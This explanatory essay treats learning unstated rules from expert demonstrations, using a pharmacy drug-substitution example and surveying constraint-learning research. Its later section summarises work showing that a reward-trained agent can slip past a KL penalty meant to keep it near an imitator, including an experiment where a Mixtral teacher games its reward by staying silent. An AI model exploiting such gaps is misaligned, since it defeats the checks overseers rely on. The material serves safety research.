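Developers also train language-model agents on demonstrations, but no one has proven that a situation missing from those demonstrations caused any particular failure by such an agent. A developer would have to show that the training data lacked the situation, and that adding it while keeping everything else the same changed the agent's behaviour. The driving results are not enough to prove this for language models, which also learn from written descriptions of dangers that nobody has demonstrated to them.

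## Which records or experiments would separate the two?

Waiting for nine critical shortages could take one pharmacy almost 25 years, but the company has quicker options. Some show how often a chance to substitute arose, and others show how often a pharmacist would take it. Asking directly can reveal the rule itself.

### A log of missed chances

The simplest remedy is to record the opportunity as well as the action. In the dispensing file, an occasion when the pharmacist had no opportunity looks the same as one when the pharmacist passed it up. With opportunities recorded, the company can tell the two apart and estimate q and r separately.

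Zhao gives the information that N labelled occasions carry about the two rates:

| | q | r |
|---|---|---|
| **q** | N/(q(1 − q)) | 0 |
| **r** | 0 | Nq/(r(1 − r)) |

This matrix has full rank, so enough labelled occasions determine both rates. Because the off-diagonal entries are zero, a change in one rate can no longer compensate for a change in the other. The entry for r contains Nq rather than N because only occasions with an opportunity show how the pharmacist responds to one.

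Zhao simulated 4,000 sets of labelled data at each of several sizes, with q = 0.35 and r = 0.60. With 32 occasions, the average error was 0.067 for q and 0.121 for r. With 512 occasions, the errors were 0.017 and 0.029. Sixteen times as much data reduced the errors to about a quarter, as is usual for estimates of a proportion.

Opportunities are much rarer in the pharmacy. If A runs out for 1% of prescriptions and r is 0.3, the company needs about 16,000 labelled records to estimate r with an average error of 0.029. The critical context occurs once in 200,000 dispensings, and labels can only identify opportunities that occur, so the company would need about 32 million labelled records for the same accuracy there.

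These figures also rest on the assumption that the rules allow the substitution. The company can't get r from a log without substitutions, but it can get n, the number of missed opportunities, and combine it with a use rate from related drugs.

The log needs at least these entries for every prescription for A:

| Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|
| Stock of A when the patient arrived | To know whether the eliciting context occurred |
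| Stock of B at that moment, and anything that made B unsuitable for the patient | To know whether the pharmacist could have substituted |
| What the pharmacist did instead | To confirm that the pharmacist made a choice, and to see what a rule might allow |

The record must include patients who left with nothing. A file of dispensed drugs omits them, so it may omit most of the missed opportunities. If the pharmacist sent patients away in six of ten shortages, the company would count only four missed opportunities instead of ten. At r = 0.3 and even starting odds, it would put the probability of permission at 0.19 instead of 0.03.

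A log can also contain false opportunities. The shelf may hold one box of B that the pharmacist has promised to somebody else. If only 60% of the logged opportunities were real, the effective use rate would be 0.18 instead of 0.3, and ten logged misses would leave the probability of permission at 0.12. A company that didn't know about the reserved boxes would still calculate 0.03.

The company can check a sample of the 10,000 prescriptions already in the file, though it is too late to log them. Suppose it compares 300 randomly chosen records with old stocktakes and delivery notes, and finds six occasions when A was out of stock and B was available. The opportunity rate is then about 2%, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. Even at 0.7%, the file should contain about 70 opportunities. If a pharmacist would substitute in 30% of them, deciding each case independently, the chance of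 finding no substitutions would be less than one in a billion. However, a sample of 300 would almost certainly contain no opportunities in the critical context, so the company would learn only that the rate there is probably below 1%.

### Repeated visits to a quiet pond

Ecologists face a similar problem when they survey animals. A surveyor who hears no toads at a pond can't tell whether the pond has none or whether they were quiet that evening. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, separate the two possibilities by using repeated visits. They write ψ for the probability that the species is present at a site, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the probability that each visit detects it if it is there. The probability that five visits detect nothing is

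ψ(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅) + (1 − ψ).

The company can apply this formula to the pharmacy by treating each pair of drugs as a site and each year of records as a visit.

| Term | At the pond | In the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | The probability that toads are present | The probability that the rules allow the substitution |
| p₁ | The chance of hearing them on the first visit if they are present | The chance that the first year's records contain the substitution if the rules allow it |
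| ψ(1 − p₁)…(1 − p₅) | Toads are present, but nobody heard them | The rules allow the substitution, but it never appeared |
| 1 − ψ | There are no toads | A rule forbids the substitution |

Dividing the third row by the whole expression gives the probability of permission after five years without a substitution. This is Bayes' theorem again, with ψ as the starting probability. Repeated visits let the company estimate ψ and p from the records instead of guessing them.

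Suppose the company has two years of records for 100 pairs of drugs. The substitution appears in both years for 8 pairs, in one year for 24 and in neither for 68. If every permitted substitution has the same chance p of appearing in a year, the expected ratio of pairs seen in both years to pairs seen in one is p² to 2p(1 − p). The observed ratio is 1 to 3, so p is 0.4. A permitted pair then has a 0.16 chance of appearing in both years, and 8 such pairs imply that about 50 are permitted. The company has seen 32 of those, so about 18 of the 68 pairs it never saw substituted are also permitted. With only one year of records, it could have estimated only the product ψp, at about 0.2.

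MacKenzie and colleagues assume that no site gains or loses the species during the survey, that nobody reports a species that isn't there, and that detections at different sites are independent. Their method would therefore require that the pharmacy's rules stay the same for both years and that the pharmacist never make a forbidden substitution. *Estimating site occupancy, colonization, and local extinction* extends the method to sites that a species colonises or abandons, which would help if a regulator revised the list of permitted substitutions.

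The example also assumes that all permitted pairs are equally easy to observe, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that 50 pairs are permitted, but the drug runs out regularly for only 25 of them. Each of these has a 0.8 chance of appearing in a year, and the other 25 never appear. On average, 16 pairs would appear in both years, 8 in only one and 76 in neither. The same calculation would then give p = 0.8 and only 25 permitted pairs, so the company would think that about one of the 76 unseen pairs was permitted, when in fact 26 were.

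MacKenzie and colleagues can allow for such differences by letting p depend on measured conditions, such as the air temperature during a visit. The equivalent for the pharmacy is the number of days when A was out of stock and B was available, so the company would need the stock log after all.

The method was applied to wetlands around Washington and Baltimore, where volunteers spent three minutes listening for frogs and toads after sundown. They heard American toads at 10 of the 29 sites analysed, or 34%. After allowing for missed toads, the estimated share of sites with toads was 49%. The true share was unknown, and the standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with a true share close to 34%.

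In simulations, estimates of the share of occupied sites were reasonably accurate with at least five visits and a detection probability of 0.3 or more. With two visits, the probability had to be at least 0.5, so two years would be too few for the 100 drug pairs. When the detection probability was low, the estimate was sometimes close to 100%, with a misleadingly small standard error. A company that used the method on rare shortages could therefore become confident that nearly every substitution was permitted.

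### Films that never appeared on the screen

Designers of recommender systems have to decide what it means when someone has never watched a film. The person may not want to watch it, or the service may never have shown it to them. Exposure models treat the chance of a viewing as the chance that the service showed the film multiplied by the chance that the person then chose it.

If a service knows that it listed a film for 10% of its users, and 2% of all users watched it, then 20% of those who saw the film listed chose it. A service can record what it displays, while a pharmacy has to record its shortages separately. Without a display record, the designer has to estimate exposure from something else, such as the film's popularity. This works only if the estimate reflects how often people saw the film listed, but popularity also depends on how much people like it.

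The method also works only if exposure is above zero. For a film that the service never showed, the calculation divides zero viewings by zero displays, which is undefined. The same is true of B if A never ran out.

### Closing only the part of the world that the data cover

A company could apply the closed-world assumption only to situations it has recorded, treating a missing action as excluded there and as unknown elsewhere. *STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) uses this approach for a robot that rearranges objects on a table. The robot uses photographs taken before and after each action to learn a model in the style of STRIPS, a planning language that lists what must be true before an action and what the action changes.

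Recordings of successful actions show when an action is possible but never when it is impossible. A model in which every action is always possible would fit them all. Ajith and Chamzas therefore look for actions that are missing at states where the robot has at least one recorded action. They ignore missing actions at other states. The model should rule out the missing actions they count, but it may make exceptions, because the robot may just not have tried the action. The program that builds the model first tries to reproduce the recorded changes, then to make as few exceptions as possible, and only then to keep the model simple.

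They tested the method on a task with simulated images and on a similar one with real photographs. The table shows the effect of removing the negative evidence.

| Images | Unrecorded actions still allowed, with negative evidence | Without it | Planning success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 9 | 6,864 | 0% |
| Real | 13 | 6,893 | 0% |

The counts are numbers of state-action pairs. The simulated task had 101 states and 70 actions, or 7,070 possible pairs, so the model without negative evidence allowed at least 97% of them. It also treated the 101 states as only two. When Ajith and Chamzas required it to distinguish at least the right number of states, it still allowed all 6,864 unrecorded pairs, and planning remained poor.

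The robot may have been able to perform some of the unrecorded actions, so these counts measure how permissive the models were, not how many mistakes they made. Ajith and Chamzas also tested plans against a map that covered only the recorded part of the task, so a plan could get no credit for using a possible move that nobody had recorded. The test is therefore weak evidence about how many such moves the method wrongly excluded.

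One of their examples shows how incomplete coverage can lengthen a plan. The robot had to put a peach and a can of soup in new places and finish with a mug in its hand. Four actions would have been enough, but one step required holding the soup while the other objects were in an arrangement that the recordings did not contain. The shortest plan through the recorded states took 20 actions.

The method learns what the robot is able to do, not what it is allowed to do. The robot can't pick up a mug from an empty spot, but the pharmacist can hand over B whether or not a rule forbids it. Ajith and Chamzas also tried to cover many states and actions when they collected data, whereas a pharmacist doesn't try every possible response to a shortage.

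The company could allow for this by making the penalty for an exception depend on the evidence. Under the calculation for known opportunities, n missed chances lower the log odds of permission by −n × ln(1 − r). At r = 0.3, the penalty for allowing B should therefore be 0.36 after one missed opportunity and 3.6 after ten. If A never ran out, there should be no penalty. Ajith and Chamzas apply the same penalty to every exception, which is reasonable for a robot that tries a wide range of actions but much less so for a pharmacist.

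### Setting the expert a revealing task

A learner that can request new demonstrations does not have to wait for the expert to have an opportunity to show the behaviour. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where the expert starts and finishes in order to reduce its uncertainty. Kim and colleagues' ten maze tasks also gave the experts different goals, but the learner did not choose them.

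The method represents the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate at every point and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It then repeats four steps.

1. Fit the model to places where earlier demonstrations ran right up against the constraint.
2. Draw several possible constraints from the model, and find the point on each one's boundary where the model is least certain.
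3. Choose a start and a goal so that the expert's best route is likely to touch the boundary near that point.
4. Ask for a demonstration between them and add it to the data.

In the small grid, a learner unsure about Y would ask for a demonstration with a goal just beyond it.

Qiu and colleagues compared their method with one that chose starts and goals at random. The table shows the percentage of sampled points that each method correctly classified as safe or unsafe. (The unicycle is a simple model of a wheeled vehicle, and the quadcopter is a small drone.)

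| Simulated task | Chosen starts and goals | Random starts and goals |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

For the quadcopter, choosing the tasks reduced the error from 5.8% to 0.8%. In the unicycle tests, both methods classified most of the space inside the obstacles correctly, and the chosen demonstrations helped mainly near the edges. Qiu and colleagues also report better results for a seven-joint robot arm, but they give no accuracy figure because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample.

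These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. In the simulations, a program played the expert and looked for the shortest safe route, so a detour was much stronger evidence than it would be from a person who sometimes takes a longer route than necessary. The learner also had to choose starting points without knowing where the forbidden region was. Qiu and colleagues required only a 55% estimated probability of safety for most starts and goals, and 30% for one group. Thresholds this low may be acceptable in a simulation, but not when a mistake could hurt a patient.

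### Staging a shortage

The company can do something similar by arranging a shortage. It could give pharmacists written cases, send an actor with a prescription, or actually remove A from the shelf. In each case, the company knows an opportunity has occurred, so it can learn about the pharmacist's response without knowing q. A staged shortage can't show how often shortages occur in ordinary work.

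The company can also choose a case in which a pharmacist who was free to give B almost certainly would. For example, B might be on the shelf and suit the patient, with no other pharmacy open until morning. If this raises r to 0.9, two refusals lower the probability of permission from 0.5 to 0.01. At r = 0.3, they would lower it only to 0.33.

To find out what kind of rule applies, the company should vary the case. If pharmacists refuse to give B when they can't reach the doctor but give it when the doctor agrees, the rule is probably "not without the doctor's approval". If the company tested only cases in which nobody can reach the doctor, it couldn't tell that rule from a complete ban.

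Removing A from a real shelf could delay treatment, and in the critical context it could kill someone. Written cases avoid this risk, but pharmacists may behave differently when they know they are being tested. They may break fewer rules, which would make the results clearer, but they may also avoid permitted actions that look risky. If the test lowered r from 0.3 to 0.1, ten refusals would leave the probability that the action is permitted at 0.26 instead of 0.03.

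The company can check for this by including a drug whose substitute the rules clearly allow. If pharmacists refuse that substitution too, their refusal to give B is weak evidence of a rule. The company should also test several pharmacists, in case one refuses out of habit.

### Asking the expert

Asking the pharmacist is even easier, but the company has to ask about the rule itself. "Has A ever run out while B was on the shelf?" is about how often the opportunity arose, and "What would you do if it did?" is about what the pharmacist would probably do. Of the three questions, only "Are you allowed to give B?" is about the rule.

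If pharmacists answer the last question correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, a single "no" divides the odds of permission by nine. That is about as much evidence as six missed opportunities at r = 0.3. Ten pharmacists who say "no" may be much weaker evidence than ten independent answers, because they may all have learned the same mistaken rule from one handbook. In that case, the company should ask whoever wrote the rule.

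Experiments with invented languages can compare people's answers with their behaviour. Participants rate a combination they have never heard, which is like answering a direct question, and describe a scene that calls for it, which is like responding to a staged context. In Zhao's reanalysis, ratings of unheard combinations helped slightly in predicting what people said, but ratings of words that took both forms made no detectable difference. The link was therefore specific to the unheard combinations and did not come from a general tendency to rate high or low.

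The gain from the ratings varied widely between experiments and was largest, at about 12%, in the fourth. A company that asks pharmacists about the rule should therefore still watch what they do in a staged shortage. If a pharmacist says that B is forbidden and then gives it to an actor, the pharmacist may have broken the rule or misstated it. The company can ask the pharmacist which happened and check the answer against the written rule.

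Direct questions work less well when experts can't put their rule into words. A driver may know when they are too close to a parked car without being able to state the minimum distance at every speed. There can also be too many questions to ask. With 1,000 drugs, there are 999,000 ways to give one in place of another, and no pharmacist will answer questions about them all.

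## What should a learner do while it cannot tell?

Better records may take years to collect, and A may run out tomorrow. If it does, the assistant will have to give B, decline to give it, or ask someone, without knowing whether a rule forbids giving B.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose giving B scores 1 if the rules allow it and −100 if they forbid it, while declining scores 0. If p is the probability that the rules allow B, giving B scores p − 100(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is more than 100/101, or about 99%. At even odds, giving B scores −49.5 on average.

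A file without substitutions can't raise p above this threshold, because missed opportunities only lower p, and they can easily bring it below. An assistant that starts 99.5% sure that B is permitted should give B, but after two missed opportunities at r = 0.3 it is only 98.98% sure and should decline.

If the assistant asks somebody who knows the rule, it gives B only when the answer is yes. Asking subtracts c from the value of the outcome, so it is worth p − c. That is better than declining if c is less than p, which at even odds means less than 0.5, and better than giving B without asking if c is less than 100(1 − p).

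| Probability of permission | Give B | Decline | Ask, at a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −94.95 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 | −49.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | −4.05 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.90 |

Asking is worth much less if the answer is unreliable. If pharmacists are right 90% of the time and the assistant starts at even odds, one "yes" raises the probability of permission only to 90%, which is too low to act on. The assistant would decline whatever the pharmacist said, so a single call would waste money. Two independent yeses raise the probability to 98.8%, which is still below the threshold, so a third is needed.

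The threshold also depends on what happens if the assistant declines. It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. In the critical context, where B is the only treatment in the building, giving it might gain 100 or lose 100, and the threshold falls to one half. A default that suits an ordinary shortage may therefore be wrong in an emergency.

### Keeping to what experts have done

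The most cautious default is to treat everything outside the expert data as forbidden. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that a version of this default is safe. They consider several experts who have different goals but obey the same limits. Each limit caps an average total per run, such as the minutes a driver spends too close to the car in front.

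Suppose the cap is three minutes per trip, and one driver averages one minute while another averages three. An agent that copies each driver half the time averages two minutes, which is within the cap. The same reasoning works for any cap of this kind, including ones the engineer has never thought of, so every mixture of safe policies is safe. The CoCoRL method describes each demonstrated policy by its averages on a set of features, such as speed and position. Among the policies whose averages match some mixture of the demonstrated ones, it looks for the one that does best on the new task.

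Unlike most algorithms that infer constraints, CoCoRL doesn't require the experts' rewards to be known. But the demonstrations must be safe, and the limits must be expressible as weighted sums of the chosen features. The safety guarantee doesn't cover dangers that those features don't measure.

Lindner and colleagues also proved that the permitted set can't be any larger without extra assumptions. For every policy outside it, there are goals and limits under which all the demonstrations are the best possible behaviour and that policy is unsafe. This is a good argument for the cautious default. If the company knows nothing about pharmacists' aims, and its records show some who phone the doctor and some who send patients to another branch, it can justify any mixture of those two responses but not giving B.

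Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted in this way only replays what experts have already done, so it can't meaningfully generalise and may do extremely badly on a new task. The experiments support this in part. CoCoRL was consistently safe on 10-by-10 grids with limits on visits to certain cells, but a simple program that stored the experts' policies and picked the best one for each task did exactly as well, even when the goals changed. This has to happen when rewards are linear, because a mixture of policies can't score higher than the best policy in it.

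The stored policies became unsafe when the experimenters changed how the agent moved, while CoCoRL remained safe. CoCoRL also did much better than the stored policies in a driving simulation where the limits were learned from left and right turns and the reward was then for going straight on. The simulation's features were fairly coarse, so a policy could presumably match the experts' averages without repeating their manoeuvres. The objection is therefore strongest when the features describe behaviour in fine detail.

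CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When it couldn't find a policy inside the permitted set, it used a controller that stopped the car before the intersection and earned no reward. Stopping was safe in the simulation, but a pharmacy assistant that does nothing may leave a patient without treatment.

Some robot safety filters apply the cautious default more crudely. They use a *control barrier function*, which scores states so that the robot can always stay in the region with positive scores. The filter changes the robot's planned action only as much as needed to keep the robot there. Training the function requires examples of unsafe states, which safe demonstrations don't contain.

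Yang and Sibai describe two ways of inventing unsafe examples. The first, iDBF, clones the expert's policy, simulates actions that the clone would rarely take and labels the resulting states unsafe. This treats an action as forbidden merely because it is rare. If the pharmacist sends one patient in fifty to another branch, iDBF could label that response unsafe even though it is in the file. The second, ROCBF, labels the states at the edge of the demonstrated region unsafe.

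They compared both with their own method, which infers a constraint from what the expert avoided on the way to a known goal. The table shows the results for ROCBF and their method as percentages of runs.

| Simulated task | ROCBF: collided | ROCBF: succeeded | Inferred constraint: collided | Inferred constraint: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 80.6 |
| Pendulum | 5.0 | 95.0 | 0.2 | 99.8 |
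| Car | 69.3 | 6.4 | 1.8 | 97.6 |
| Quadcopter | 75.0 | 0.0 | 17.1 | 77.2 |

As one would expect, the simple robot never crashed but seldom arrived. The car and the quadcopter did worse, because they were restricted and crashed anyway. iDBF also crashed the quadcopter in 65.7% of runs. Yang and Sibai traced some of the trouble in simpler tasks to wrong labels. ROCBF mislabelled states near the pendulum's target as the edge of the safe region, and iDBF labelled states as unsafe even when they were right beside ones the expert had visited. A filter trained on such labels can forbid many safe actions and still allow unsafe ones.

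### Allowing whatever nothing counts against

There is also a good argument for the opposite default, since most of what an expert never did is harmless. The file lacks thousands of substitutions that nobody happened to need. With the payoffs above, making an unrecorded substitution gains about 0.9 on average if the rules forbid one in 1,000 of them, but loses about 1 if they forbid one in 50. The default is reasonable only if fewer than about one in 101 of the acts it covers are forbidden, and forbidden acts may be far more common among substitutions for dangerous drugs.

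People face the same choice when they learn rules. Nichols and Gaus point out in *Unspoken Rules* that many possible actions have never been expressly permitted or prohibited. A learner can assume that whatever the rules don't prohibit is permitted, which philosophers call the principle of natural liberty, or that whatever the rules don't permit is prohibited, which is called residual prohibition.

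In learning experiments, people who learned prohibitions tended to infer that anything not forbidden was allowed (natural liberty), and people who learned permissions tended to infer that anything not permitted was forbidden (residual prohibition). This seems sensible, since a pair missing from a handbook's list of forbidden substitutions is probably allowed, while a pair missing from a list of approved substitutions probably isn't. People who learned both kinds of rule leaned somewhat towards natural liberty.

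The dispensing file looks more like the second handbook, but nobody tried to make it complete, so it gives much less reason to treat whatever it omits as forbidden.

Algorithms that seek the fewest constraints needed to explain the demonstrations tend to permit behaviour the expert never produced. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, start from the cautious default and loosen it. In their example, an agent must get from the bottom left of a square to the top right, and the expert goes along the bottom and then up the right-hand side.

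1. The method covers the expert's path with two rectangles.
2. It writes six rules against leaving them.
3. It trains an agent to seek reward under these rules, and counts how often the agent breaks each one.
4. It deletes the rules that the agent seldom breaks.

The agent keeps trying to cut the corner, so the rule against the upper left of the square is kept, like the rule against X in the small grid, and the other rules are dropped.

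(The paper builds on Lindner and colleagues' convexity argument and claims that a union of rectangles is always convex. The L-shaped region in its own example is not, so their safety proof doesn't carry over.)

Step 4 is risky in rare situations. If the critical context seldom arises in training, a rule against giving B in that context will seldom be broken, so the method will delete it. Baert and colleagues also found that the learned rules didn't transfer well between two tasks in which a simulated robot had to avoid the same kind of hazards while either reaching a goal or pushing a box to one.

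| Rules learned from | Task the robot then did | Reward | Cost of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | Reaching a goal | 13.9 | 27.9 |
| Pushing a box | Reaching a goal | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Pushing a box | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 26.2 |
| Reaching a goal | Pushing a box | 0.6 | 54.5 |

The rules from the pushing task were so strict that the robot hardly reached its goals. The rules from the goal task were too loose for the pushing task, where violations doubled with no gain in reward.

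### Growing more cautious further from the data

A learner doesn't have to draw a sharp line at the edge of the data. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, present an algorithm called SafeQIL that becomes more cautious as states become less familiar. It knows the task's reward but not the constraints. A network called a discriminator estimates φ, the probability that a state belongs with the demonstrated ones, and SafeQIL values each step at

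φ × reward + (1 − φ) × ln φ.

For a reward of 1, the step is worth 0.89 if φ is 0.9, 0.15 if φ is 0.5, and −1.97 if φ is 0.1. SafeQIL is also designed to keep the long-run value of an unfamiliar state from exceeding that of a similar demonstrated one, although the published formula picks the least similar demonstrated state, presumably by mistake. An agent that has strayed can still earn reward by returning to familiar states.

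Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded people steering simulated robots with a keyboard and used 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The next table compares SafeQIL with an unconstrained agent and with VICRL, an algorithm that infers an explicit constraint. Cost is the simulator's penalty for unsafe behaviour.

| Task | Cost, no constraints | Cost, VICRL | Cost, SafeQIL | Reward, VICRL | Reward, SafeQIL | Reward, people |
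|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 49.2 | 63.0 | 34.2 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 11.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392.2 | 5.5 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 24.3 |
| Press buttons | 299.3 | 34.7 | 70.1 | −14.1 | −3.8 | 14.1 |
| Push an object | 245.4 | 55.8 | 57.2 | −9.1 | −0.6 | 7.5 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on all four tasks, by 30% to 92%. VICRL had a lower average cost on three of them, but it earned much less reward than SafeQIL on two of those three. People completed all four tasks at zero cost, so neither algorithm came close to the behaviour it learned from. The averages come from only three training runs, and the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost on the button-pressing task was larger than the mean.

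Removing the limit on the values of unfamiliar states lowered the average cost of reaching a goal from 34.2 to 29.0, but made the cost vary about five times as much between runs. The limit therefore seems to make the algorithm more consistent rather than safer on average.

Familiarity is also an imperfect guide to what is permitted. Suppose the file contains a hundred shortages of A, and the pharmacist phoned the doctor each time. That is strong evidence of a rule against giving B. But the shortage is now a familiar state, and SafeQIL's discriminator takes only states as input, so giving B is penalised only if it leads to an unfamiliar state. A measure of familiarity that also included actions would penalise B, but it would do so equally if A had never run out.

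### Why staying close to an imitator excludes so little

Developers of language models often train a model to imitate people and then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty or limit on how far it moves from the imitator. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the imitator. To calculate it, they divide the new model's probability of taking an action by the imitator's, take the logarithm, and average the result over the actions the new model takes. If the new model always takes an action that the imitator would take with probability ε, the divergence is ln(1/ε).

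An action with probability zero under the imitator therefore carries an infinite penalty, but one with a probability of one in 1,000 carries a penalty of only 6.9 nats. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β can be found by multiplying each of the imitator's probabilities by exp(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and the one-in-1,000 action earns a reward 1 higher than the alternative, its odds rise about 22,000-fold and its probability becomes 96%.

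In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes it a poor safeguard to keep a capable agent close to an imitator. Their argument has four premises.

1. A good Bayesian imitator in a new situation must give some probability to actions that the expert would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
2. An agent trained for reward can seek out those actions and make them likely.
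3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. The imitator should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

The pharmacy illustrates the first premise. If A never ran out, the company puts even odds on a rule against B, and r is 0.3, then a Bayesian imitator should give B in a shortage with probability 15%. An assistant rewarded whenever a patient leaves with a drug could give B in every shortage, and its KL divergence from the imitator would be 1.9 nats. If the expert had instead passed up ten opportunities to give B, the imitator's probability would fall to 0.8%, but the divergence would rise only to 4.8 nats.

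Cohen and colleagues prove a general version. Any hypothesis about how the expert behaves can be altered by adding the clause "until some event that has never happened, and then maximise reward". The original and altered hypotheses make the same predictions until the event occurs, so no amount of data from before it can favour one over the other. Their relative weight stays as the prior set it, and the prior depends on how much the clause lengthens the program. If the clause adds 20 bits, the altered hypotheses keep about a millionth of the total weight. Once the event occurs, an agent can follow them for as long as it likes and incur a single penalty of about 14 nats.

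More training data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. In the pharmacy, the first shortage of A would be such an event. In the theory, more data raise the penalty more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

Training the imitator on more demonstrations keeps the expert close to the imitator, but doesn't keep the agent close to the expert. If the expert never gives B and the imitator gives it once in 1,000 shortages, an agent that copies the imitator exactly is at distance zero from the imitator but infinitely far from the expert.

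#### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether real models behave like this, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an openly available language model, play both a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher for reward, with the original model as the imitator. The reward depended on how positive a separate program rated the student's replies. The budget was fixed at 10 or 20 nats for a whole conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of words).

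The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently a safer result than a conversation would bring. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used most of the distance it needed in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added very little. With 10 nats, it did the same with moderate success. Longer conversations under the same budget had at least as large a share of empty turns, so keeping the average distance per token small did not prevent the silence.

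GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one in 88.7% of pairs, and over the 10-nat one in 84.7%. Cohen and colleagues point out that 10 nats corresponds to odds of about one in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even that share of real conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They conclude that the imitator made the behaviour much more likely than it is among people. But they didn't count such conversations in Mixtral's training data, and web text may contain many transcripts with blank turns.

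The experiment supports the second and fourth premises better than the third. Cohen and colleagues accept that silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best policy for this reward, so they haven't shown that high-reward policies are simple in general. The theorem concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer can run, and it shows that a dangerous policy exists within the budget, not that training will find it. Still, the first premise needs little theory. Any imitator that is uncertain about a situation will give the wrong action some probability, and a KL limit treats that probability the same way whether it reflects uncertainty or permission.

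### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to stay close to a more pessimistic imitator, which some of them introduced in an earlier paper. This imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the expert and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the expert for help.

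Suppose there are two models of the pharmacy. In one, a rule forbids B, so the pharmacist always phones the doctor. In the other, the pharmacist is free to choose and gives B in 30% of shortages.

| | Gives B | Phones the doctor | Asks for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a rule | 0 | 1 | – |
| Model without a rule | 0.3 | 0.7 | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator, at even odds | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0 |
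| Pessimistic imitator | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Giving B now has an infinite KL cost, so no reward can buy it while the first model remains in the set.

The imitator is guaranteed never to give an action a higher probability than the expert would, as long as the true model of the expert stays in the set. An agent kept within some distance of this imitator is then at least as close to the expert. The true model must be among those the imitator considers at the start. To hold the chance of ever dropping it below 1%, the engineer has to keep every model whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the likelier ones, where α is below 1% of the true model's prior weight. If that prior weight is one in a million, α has to be less than one in 100 million, and the set may contain a great many wrong models that disagree with each other.

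The imitator will therefore ask often at first, but not for ever, because the sum over all time of the cube of its probability of asking is finite. If the sum were 5, for example, the probability could exceed 10% on at most 5,000 occasions. Each request also produces a record of what the expert does when the models disagree, a kind of record the dispensing file lacks.

Nobody has yet built a practical version of Cohen and colleagues' proposal. The exact method requires too much computation, and they are reluctant to recommend substituting a small collection of trained models where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility. Even if the proposal works, an agent that can only do what the expert might have done, or ask for help, will seldom find a better response than the expert's.

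It also requires an expert who answers in time. If A runs out overnight and nobody can be reached, the assistant can only give B or decline. How sure it needs to be before giving B depends on how ill the patient is.
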